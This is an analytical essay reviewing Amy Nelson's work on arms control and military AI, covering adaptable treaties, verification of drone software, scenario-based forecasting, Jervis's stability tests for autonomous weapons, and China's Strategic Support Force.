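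This case also bears on the objection that flexible duties are easier to evade. A government that wants to build a forbidden weapon can say that conditions have changed and the old limit no longer makes sense. Smith answers that the parties must agree to any change, so none can rewrite its own duties alone. This prevents that kind of evasion, but it also gives each party a veto, and a government that benefits from an outdated rule can refuse to update it. Russia's vetoes in the Wassenaar Arrangement have had much the same effect on control lists.

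Consultative bodies have a similar limit. Nelson praised the Joint Commission that settled disputes under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, but the United States left the deal in May 2018, a few weeks after her paper appeared. The commission could resolve disagreements among governments that wanted the deal to survive, but it could not make a government stay. In 2025, Nelson still cited the deal's relative success in arguing for flexible, multilateral diplomacy with Iran (New America, *A Future Strategy*, 2025).

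Her 2022 essay applies some of the same thinking to export controls. She proposed threat-based controls, closer coordination among the regimes, faster updates to control lists, and industry participation. A threat-based control would presumably begin with a danger, such as an attack by a swarm of drones, and cover whatever technology makes it possible, so officials would not have to name every component in advance. However, exporters would still need to know whether a particular motor requires a licence, and a broad description can cover harmless products, as happened with intrusion software.

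### The arms control paradox

Nelson argues in her 2026 book that growing uncertainty makes agreements covering several countries and several kinds of weapon both more necessary and harder to reach. Past treaties assumed transparency, reciprocity and predictability, and she thinks these assumptions no longer hold among several major powers with advanced technology. She therefore recommends managing ambiguity instead of trying to eliminate it.

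In the 2018 paper, Nelson notes that each additional country or subject makes a negotiation more complex and adds new uncertainty. A broad agreement may handle uncertainty better than a narrow one, but it is harder to reach.

The treaty on conventional forces, one of Nelson's best examples of a durable agreement, was possible only because diplomats narrowed its scope. Earlier talks had tried to balance conventional and nuclear forces in Europe together, and she says that they "failed miserably". The later negotiators succeeded after dropping nuclear weapons from the agenda.

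CSIS's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) introduces a book of the same name by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, who argues that uncertainty, particularly from domestic instability, can create the conditions for arms control. In one route Vaynman describes, states hedge by accepting agreements with only light monitoring. This partly supports Nelson, since it shows why uncertain governments might want a deal. But a lightly monitored deal would not provide the steady information that Nelson's approach depends on.

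In March 2026, Nelson and the Brookings scholar Michael O'Hanlon suggested a way around the paradox in Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age*. They begin with the difficulty of setting equal limits for three powers. If the United States, Russia and China each accepted New START's old ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads, Russia and China together could have 3,100, twice the American number, and the United States would not accept that. If Russia and China were instead limited to a combined 1,550, they would average 775 each, half the American limit, and both would refuse.

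They would therefore give up binding ceilings for now. Governments would exchange data, declare their force plans and endorse rough political benchmarks that discourage large expansions. Britain and France would take part from the start, and India, Pakistan and Israel might join later. The exchanges would cover shorter-range weapons and missile defences as well as long-range nuclear forces. Monitoring would check whether each country's behaviour was consistent with its declared plans, without trying to verify exact numbers.

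This is easier to negotiate than a treaty, and it is openly not intended to rebuild trust. It could also work as a first step, in line with the dissertation's advice to expect less in the short term and build on modest measures. The weakness is that a country can declare a large build-up and then carry it out in full compliance. If China announced a plan for 1,000 warheads by 2030, its rivals would know what to expect, which should reduce worst-case planning, but they would still face 1,000 warheads. The political benchmarks might discourage such a build-up, though Brookings gives no figure for them. Lewis's proposed pledge on missiles and bombers is also non-binding, but it does include a number.

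New START's last years support Nelson and O'Hanlon's emphasis on information. Atlantic Council (2026) describes the treaty as a "hollow shell" once Russia suspended its participation. The legal ceilings remained, but without inspections and data exchanges they gave each side much less assurance about the other.

### Counting drones that can change

Software makes the gap between numbers and information much wider. Suppose two countries agree to keep no more than 500 armed drones each. (The example is not Nelson's.) In March, inspectors visit one country's bases and count 500. Each drone has its own operator, who chooses where it goes and approves every target. In April, the country installs new software that lets the drones find targets and divide them among themselves, so one person can supervise 50 drones. When inspectors return in June, they again count 500, because the software has not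 changed the number of drones.

The country has kept the agreement, and the inspectors have made no mistake. But a force that needed 500 operators in March now needs ten, and it may be able to attack faster than people can review its choices. The count was a reasonable measure of the force only while the drones' abilities stayed fixed.

Besides counting airframes, inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A new fingerprint would reveal an update, but not whether it fixed a faulty battery gauge or removed the operator from targeting decisions. The owner could also install a different version after the inspectors left. Inspectors could watch the drones in a test, but the owner could change the software after that too. They could also examine the onboard computers, since a drone with a weak processor cannot run demanding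 software. That limit would be harder to evade, though it would become less effective as developers made capable models smaller.

Under an agreement designed to manage uncertainty, each country could declare what its drones may do without an operator's approval and notify the other before that changes. A standing commission could discuss disputed updates and revise the definitions. Analysts could not verify a declaration from its text alone, but they could compare it with military exercises, training manuals and intelligence. If a country declared that a human approves every strike but trained only one operator for every 50 drones, that would cast doubt on its declaration. The commission would have to work quickly, because an army at war might update its drones every week.

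Nelson's main statements of the remedy offer a sensible principle, that agreements should track how capabilities change, but no technical method this specific. The 2018 paper does not discuss AI. Her 2026 article with O'Hanlon proposes including defences against drones in data exchanges and recommends "emerging monitoring technologies" where inspections are politically impossible, but does not name those technologies. Neither text explains what inspectors would examine in an AI system, who would have access to the code, or what would count as a violation.

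According to Just Security's *What Lies Ahead for Nuclear Technology and Security in 2026* (2026), few shared rules cover the military use of AI in strategic contexts, partly because existing agreements define the technologies they regulate narrowly. States mostly rely on their own doctrine, internal safeguards and informal exchanges. The important choices, according to the article, will concern how people and machines share decisions, how much to automate, and how to build systems that fail safely. The article also warns that AI tools for analysing a crisis could amplify worst-case assumptions. This might reinforce one of the habits that Nelson wants negotiators to resist.

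The United States and China say they have at least agreed on a principle of human control. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI more generally in Shenzhen in November 2026. China's account of the talks, as Catherine Thorbecke describes it in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

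Even if the promise were written down, "involved" could mean that a person approves each of the 500 drones' targets or that a commander gives one order to launch them all. Nelson and O'Hanlon defend ambiguity in arms control, but only when it is bounded and each side can interpret what the other is doing. An unwritten promise with no agreed meaning does not meet that condition. A useful next step would be for each government to publish its own definition of human involvement, which would require no inspections and would show how far the governments differ.

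A more basic objection is that states use arms control to compete. They may enter talks to learn a rival's secrets or to lock in an advantage. Nelson acknowledges that such suspicions plagued SALT I, and she treats them as a further source of uncertainty. But sometimes the suspicion is correct, and then better information will confirm the conflict instead of easing it. The problem would be acute for military AI, because inspectors who learned how a drone recognises its targets could help their own side deceive it.

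The best reply draws on Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, whose work from the early 1960s Nelson uses in the 2018 paper. They argued that rivals can benefit from limited agreements that make a first strike less attractive, even while they keep competing. Brookings similarly recommends disclosing information for specific purposes without exposing operational details. In the drone example, a country could reveal that its operators must approve every target without sharing the code that finds the targets. Its rival would learn less than from a full inspection, but the country would be much more likely to agree.

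## Judging the effects of military AI: forecasts, autonomous weapons and China

Even an adaptable agreement has to start from some view of what a new weapon might do. Diplomats who want to limit autonomous drones, for example, must decide which ones worry them before most of them exist. Nelson has written about how to make such judgements and how they go wrong.

### Planning with fictional scenarios

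Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, use "futurethink" to mean predicting the effects of AI and other new technology from fictional scenarios. Governments get these scenarios from war games, simulations, worst-case planning and science fiction.

Security planners traditionally list the possible outcomes, estimate how likely and how harmful each one is, and spend money accordingly. This method works badly for rare disasters, because people round small probabilities down to zero. Before September 11, 2001, American agencies did not act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. It also leaves out any outcome that nobody has thought of. Montgomery and Nelson consider the probabilities nearly impossible to calculate for wars fought with AI.

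Futurists therefore turn to what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls possibilistic thinking, which focuses on an event's effects and sets aside its likelihood. In Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise, for example, participants worked through a smallpox attack on the United States. They learned that hospitals had no spare capacity for a sudden wave of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash, which was useful to know however likely an attack was.

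People tend to supply their own probabilities when nobody gives them any. Planners may anchor on one scenario and judge the others against it. A frightening or detailed scenario can make a merely possible event feel likely. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a country builds autonomous submarines by 2035 and, if it does, a 20 per cent chance that they can track a rival's missile submarines. The chance of both is only 8 per cent (0.4 × 0.2), yet a story containing both events often sounds more plausible than a statement of the first alone.

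Worst-case planning can also create new dangers. Montgomery and Nelson cite the researcher Nancy Kanwisher, who found that 90 per cent of the nuclear war scenarios at the RAND Corporation in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, even though such an attack was very unlikely. Fear of surprise attack led governments to keep nuclear weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental launch more likely.

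Fiction has directly influenced policy. Reagan prepared for the Reykjavik summit by reading *Red Storm Rising*, a Tom Clancy thriller, and asked about the security of nuclear command systems after watching *WarGames*, a film about a military computer. Bill Clinton increased spending on biodefence after reading a novel with a biologically implausible plot. People who watch more films about armed AI are more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, though the films may not be the cause.

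Montgomery and Nelson recommend commissioning experts to write a varied set of scenarios, including some ordinary ones. Each should be a "minimal rewrite of the future" that avoids heroic assumptions about technology and assumes only what governments and armies could actually do. It should also be creative enough to teach readers something new.

Montgomery and Nelson's examples of heroic assumptions include the "singularity", the runaway growth of machine intelligence that Ray Kurzweil predicts. Kurzweil is therefore an odd source for Nelson's own claim that innovation is accelerating. They also count machine-learning methods that did not yet exist as heroic assumptions, which looks too cautious. A planner who followed this advice in 2020 would have ruled out methods that developers have since invented. Montgomery and Nelson want scenarios to be both creative and realistic, but they offer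 no reliable way to tell a creative assumption from a heroic one.

Nelson's later work relies heavily on scenarios. According to a podcast biography, At the Boundary's *Dr. Amy J. Nelson*, her lab uses scenario planning to "anticipate structural risks" in nuclear stability and military AI. This is consistent with the 2020 paper if the lab uses scenarios to test a policy under different conditions. The threat-based export controls that Nelson proposed in 2022 are harder to reconcile with the paper, because officials would have to decide which threats to control, and a vivid danger such as a drone swarm might distract them from less dramatic ones. According to the paper, good methods for choosing policy-relevant scenarios are "sorely lacking".

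### A nuclear missile in four possible futures

The lab's study of SLCM-N, a new American missile, is the fullest example of Nelson's approach. The missile would carry a low-yield nuclear warhead and launch from attack submarines. Supporters think it would deter Russia or China from using a small nuclear weapon in a regional war. Critics think it adds little to the existing arsenal and could start the escalation it is supposed to prevent. Congress wants it in service by 2034, so both sides are relying on predictions about future conditions.

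For *Future-Proofing U.S. Nuclear Policy*, Nelson and Kvaratskhelia (2026) began by interviewing 18 nuclear experts, using a list of about 50 questions. They had expected supporters and opponents of the missile, but the answers fell into three clusters because some experts thought its value depended heavily on circumstances.

They also asked the experts to imagine the missile having the opposite effect to the one they expected. Supporters, who were usually more confident, tended to find this implausible. One said the missile would have little effect only if "catastrophic peace" broke out. Critics and undecided experts were more willing to take it seriously, although many had as much experience as the supporters.

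Participants then considered scenarios set in the mid-2030s. They picked the two uncertainties they thought would matter most: the pace of technological change, and whether other countries saw American nuclear forces as defensive or offensive. Combining steady or disruptive change with a defensive or offensive image produced four futures. Participants thought that, under steady change, the missile would be largely redundant if American forces were seen as defensive, but could be stabilising, within limits, if they were seen as offensive.

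Finally, the researchers asked experts for probabilities and used them to identify early signs that the world was moving towards one of the four futures. *A Better Crystal Ball*, the forecasting company Good Judgment's summary of an essay by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, recommends the same combination of imagined futures and regularly updated forecasts. Scoblic advised the New America study.

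This partly solves the problem that Nelson and Montgomery identified in 2020. An expert might estimate the chance that a navy demonstrates a new submarine sensor by 2029, rather than having to estimate the odds of nuclear war in 2035. A rising estimate would be a reason to take the disruptive futures more seriously.

But the method is limited by the experts' own sense of what matters, so a danger that none of them had thought of would be missing from all four futures. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia acknowledge that scenarios expose people's assumptions without removing them. They also call the undecided group's way of thinking, which closely resembles Nelson's own, "analytically well-suited" to deep uncertainty. A supporter of the missile might reply that a president in a crisis needs an answer.

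### Jervis's two tests

Part of the dispute over SLCM-N, a nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile, is that it looks like the conventional cruise missiles a submarine can also carry. A country attacked with conventional missiles might assume they were nuclear and fire its own nuclear weapons. This is a problem of strategic stability, a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for more arms.

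Robert Jervis proposed two tests for a related problem in a 1978 article on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. The first test is whether defence has the advantage over attack, for instance because holding territory is easier than taking it. The second is distinguishability, or whether defensive weapons and postures can be told apart from offensive ones. The two tests together give four possible combinations.

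| | Others can tell defence from attack | Others cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence has the advantage** | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone | Rivals may take alarm, but modest forces are enough to make each side secure |
| **Attack has the advantage** | Peaceful states can show their intentions by buying defensive arms, but aggression may still pay | Most dangerous: every preparation looks aggressive, and striking first may pay |

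In their 2025 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, Nelson and Montgomery applied these tests to cyber weapons, armed drones, lethal autonomous weapons and hypersonic glide vehicles, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way to a target. They concluded that all four could contribute to stability, and that this was more likely if arms control limited the qualities of weapons instead of their numbers.

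That view is compatible with Nelson's essay on how technology is breaking arms control, though it is more optimistic than the essay would lead one to expect. A technology can spread despite a control list and still help its new owners defend themselves.

### Autonomous weapons for defence and attack

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each one. Whether they are stabilising depends heavily on what they attack and from where. The illustrative cases that follow are not Nelson's.

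A country might install automatic guns along its coast and set them to shoot down missiles that come within five kilometres. The guns help the defender, and neighbouring countries can see that the guns cannot move or reach foreign territory, so they belong in the safest of Jervis's four categories.

Now suppose the country puts similar targeting software into drones that can fly 800 kilometres and search for mobile missile launchers. A rival with nuclear missiles on trucks relies on hiding them so that some will survive an attack and can be used to retaliate. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that widespread sensors, AI analysis and precise conventional weapons could together make such missiles vulnerable. A government that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to launch them early. If the drones also look like ordinary reconnaissance aircraft, they belong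 in the most dangerous box.

Many autonomous weapons are harder to classify as offensive or defensive. A short-range anti-tank drone can help a defender stop an invasion, but it can also help the invader destroy the defender's tanks. Nelson has urged the United States to prioritise machines that clear landmines, but even a robot that makes a field safe for farmers could clear a path for an army.

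The effect of new weapons on stability may also depend on how many each side has. In a 2019 article, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled ground invasions and found that extra investment by both sides favours the attacker at first, because the defender cannot cover every gap, but favours the defender once both sides have invested enough. If the same is true of drones, a border with a few hundred on each side could be less stable than one with many thousands. Montgomery noted in 2020 that research on new weapons and stability, including Garfinkel and Dafoe's, had reached different conclusions depending on the technology, the scale of investment and the stage of a conflict.

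Limits on weapons' qualities could push them towards the safer boxes. Two countries might ban autonomous drones with a range above 50 kilometres, or allow weapons to fire without human approval only at incoming missiles. Metis' *Conventional arms control and emerging technologies* similarly argues that autonomy and glide vehicles call for qualitative arms control, because counting hardware misses what matters about them.

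A limit on range would be easier to check than a requirement to wait for approval. Inspectors can estimate a drone's range from its airframe, engine and fuel tank, but whether it waits for approval depends on software, which is as hard to verify as it was for the 500 drones. Arms control that limits a weapon's qualities therefore works best for physical qualities, which exclude much of what makes a weapon autonomous.

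Nelson and Montgomery likewise show that governments could build and use these weapons in stabilising ways, not that they will. A government may want the 800-kilometre drones precisely because they threaten its rival's missiles. *Deterring or Spiralling*, from the Dutch think tank HCSS, says that alarmist accounts often exaggerate the risks of new technologies, but that threats to retaliatory forces and to stability in a crisis are real.

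### Decisions in a crisis

Jervis's tests mostly concern what weapons can do and how they look to others. In a 2020 essay on new technologies, Christopher Chyba, a Princeton professor who studies science and international security, added a test of how a technology directly affects decisions in a crisis. A weapon can do badly on this test even if it does well on both of Jervis's.

For example, a foreign airliner with a broken transponder might stray towards the coast during a tense week, and the coastal guns' software might classify it as a missile and fire within seconds. Everyone could still see that the guns were defensive, but people would have died, and the airliner's government might believe that somebody had ordered the attack. Something similar happened in Kuwait in March 2003, when an American Patriot battery, a largely automated air-defence system, mistook a British fighter for a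 missile and shot it down, killing both crew.

AI could also rush leaders who make every decision themselves. If an AI system reports that a rival is moving its missiles and recommends acting within ten minutes, officials may not have time to request a satellite photograph to check the report. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists machine miscalculation, accidents and the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the dangers. It argues that the outcome depends mainly on whether states trust their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state with that confidence can wait, so it has less reason to use AI in risky ways.

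If that is right, the same software could be fairly safe in a country with well-hidden submarines and dangerous in a country with a few exposed missiles. Limits on the quality of weapons would help, and so would making retaliatory forces harder to destroy. Nelson's consultative bodies might help too, provided that officials could reach one another within minutes of the first shots, since a commission that meets twice a year would be too slow.

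### China's Strategic Support Force

The effects of military AI also depend on which armed forces adopt it and what they use it for. Nelson and Gerald Epstein of National Defense University examined China in *The PLA’s Strategic Support Force and AI Innovation* (Brookings, 2022). China created the Strategic Support Force (SSF) during the military reforms that began in 2015, combining space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare units from across the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. Because these units handle huge amounts of data, often faster than people can read it, the SSF seemed well suited to using military AI.

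Nelson and Epstein wanted to know whether it would have a "game-changing" effect on future wars. They studied public sources and scholarly work and consulted experts. Of 12 major military uses of AI that China was developing, they judged at least five integral to the SSF's mission:

- intelligent satellites
- software for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance
- automated cyberattack software
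- "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which software recognises and counters enemy signals as they change
- possibly autonomous vehicles

The "possibly" means that only four of the five were firm. The authors also counted uses without weighting them by importance, so the figure shows that AI suited much of the SSF's work but doesn't show that the SSF led China's military AI.

Brookings expected the SSF to be a significant user of AI but not central to the PLA's AI innovation overall. The SSF had signed more contracts for AI-related equipment than any other PLA service, but regional commands and the Joint Staff Department made the command decisions, and military research institutions probably developed the AI meant to support those decisions.

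Nelson and Epstein named several obstacles for the PLA as a whole. It had trouble attracting and keeping skilled technical staff. China could not make the most advanced chips itself, and the United States had just cut off its supply. Western universities had become wary of working with Chinese researchers. The PLA also had little recent combat experience, so it lacked much "ground truth", meaning reliable records of battle that developers could use to train and check a system. Nelson and Epstein thought other analysts had probably overestimated China's AI, and that early systems might be fragile or unsafe.

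### After the SSF

China dissolved the SSF in April 2024, sixteen months after the study appeared. Its space and cyber departments became the Aerospace Force and the Cyberspace Force, and a new Information Support Force took charge of the military's networks.

This only weakly supports the judgement that the SSF was not central, because China kept the SSF's missions and governments reorganise their armed forces for many reasons, including control and corruption. The study's analysis of which tasks suit AI has held up better than its focus on one organisation, because satellites still produce too many images for people to examine, whichever force operates them.

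Nelson and Epstein's doubts about the PLA's progress look more dated. In 2022 they wrote that much of China's AI investment was commercial and probably not yet very relevant to military missions. Since then, commercial language models have become useful for many kinds of staff work. Reuters reported in October 2025 that PLA purchasing notices from that year named models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models for download. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, a February 2026 SIPRI analysis found that China was adding AI to the systems that manage its warships, using language models to assess threats, and adopting autonomous systems for surveillance and strikes.

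The chip shortage probably matters less for this kind of use than for the development the study had in mind. Training a leading model takes a huge number of advanced chips, but an army that downloads a finished model can run it on far fewer. This is also an example of the digital diffusion Nelson warned about, except that here the military took the technology from its own country's companies and no export control blocked it.

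The lack of combat data is harder to overcome. China last fought a major war in 1979. Its engineers can train systems on exercises, simulations and footage from other countries' wars, but none of these shows how Chinese equipment and crews would perform under attack, and neither do purchasing notices or demonstrations. According to the study, China's published plans for AI did not necessarily match its progress. The newer evidence also calls for caution, because it shows what the PLA is buying much more clearly than how well it works.
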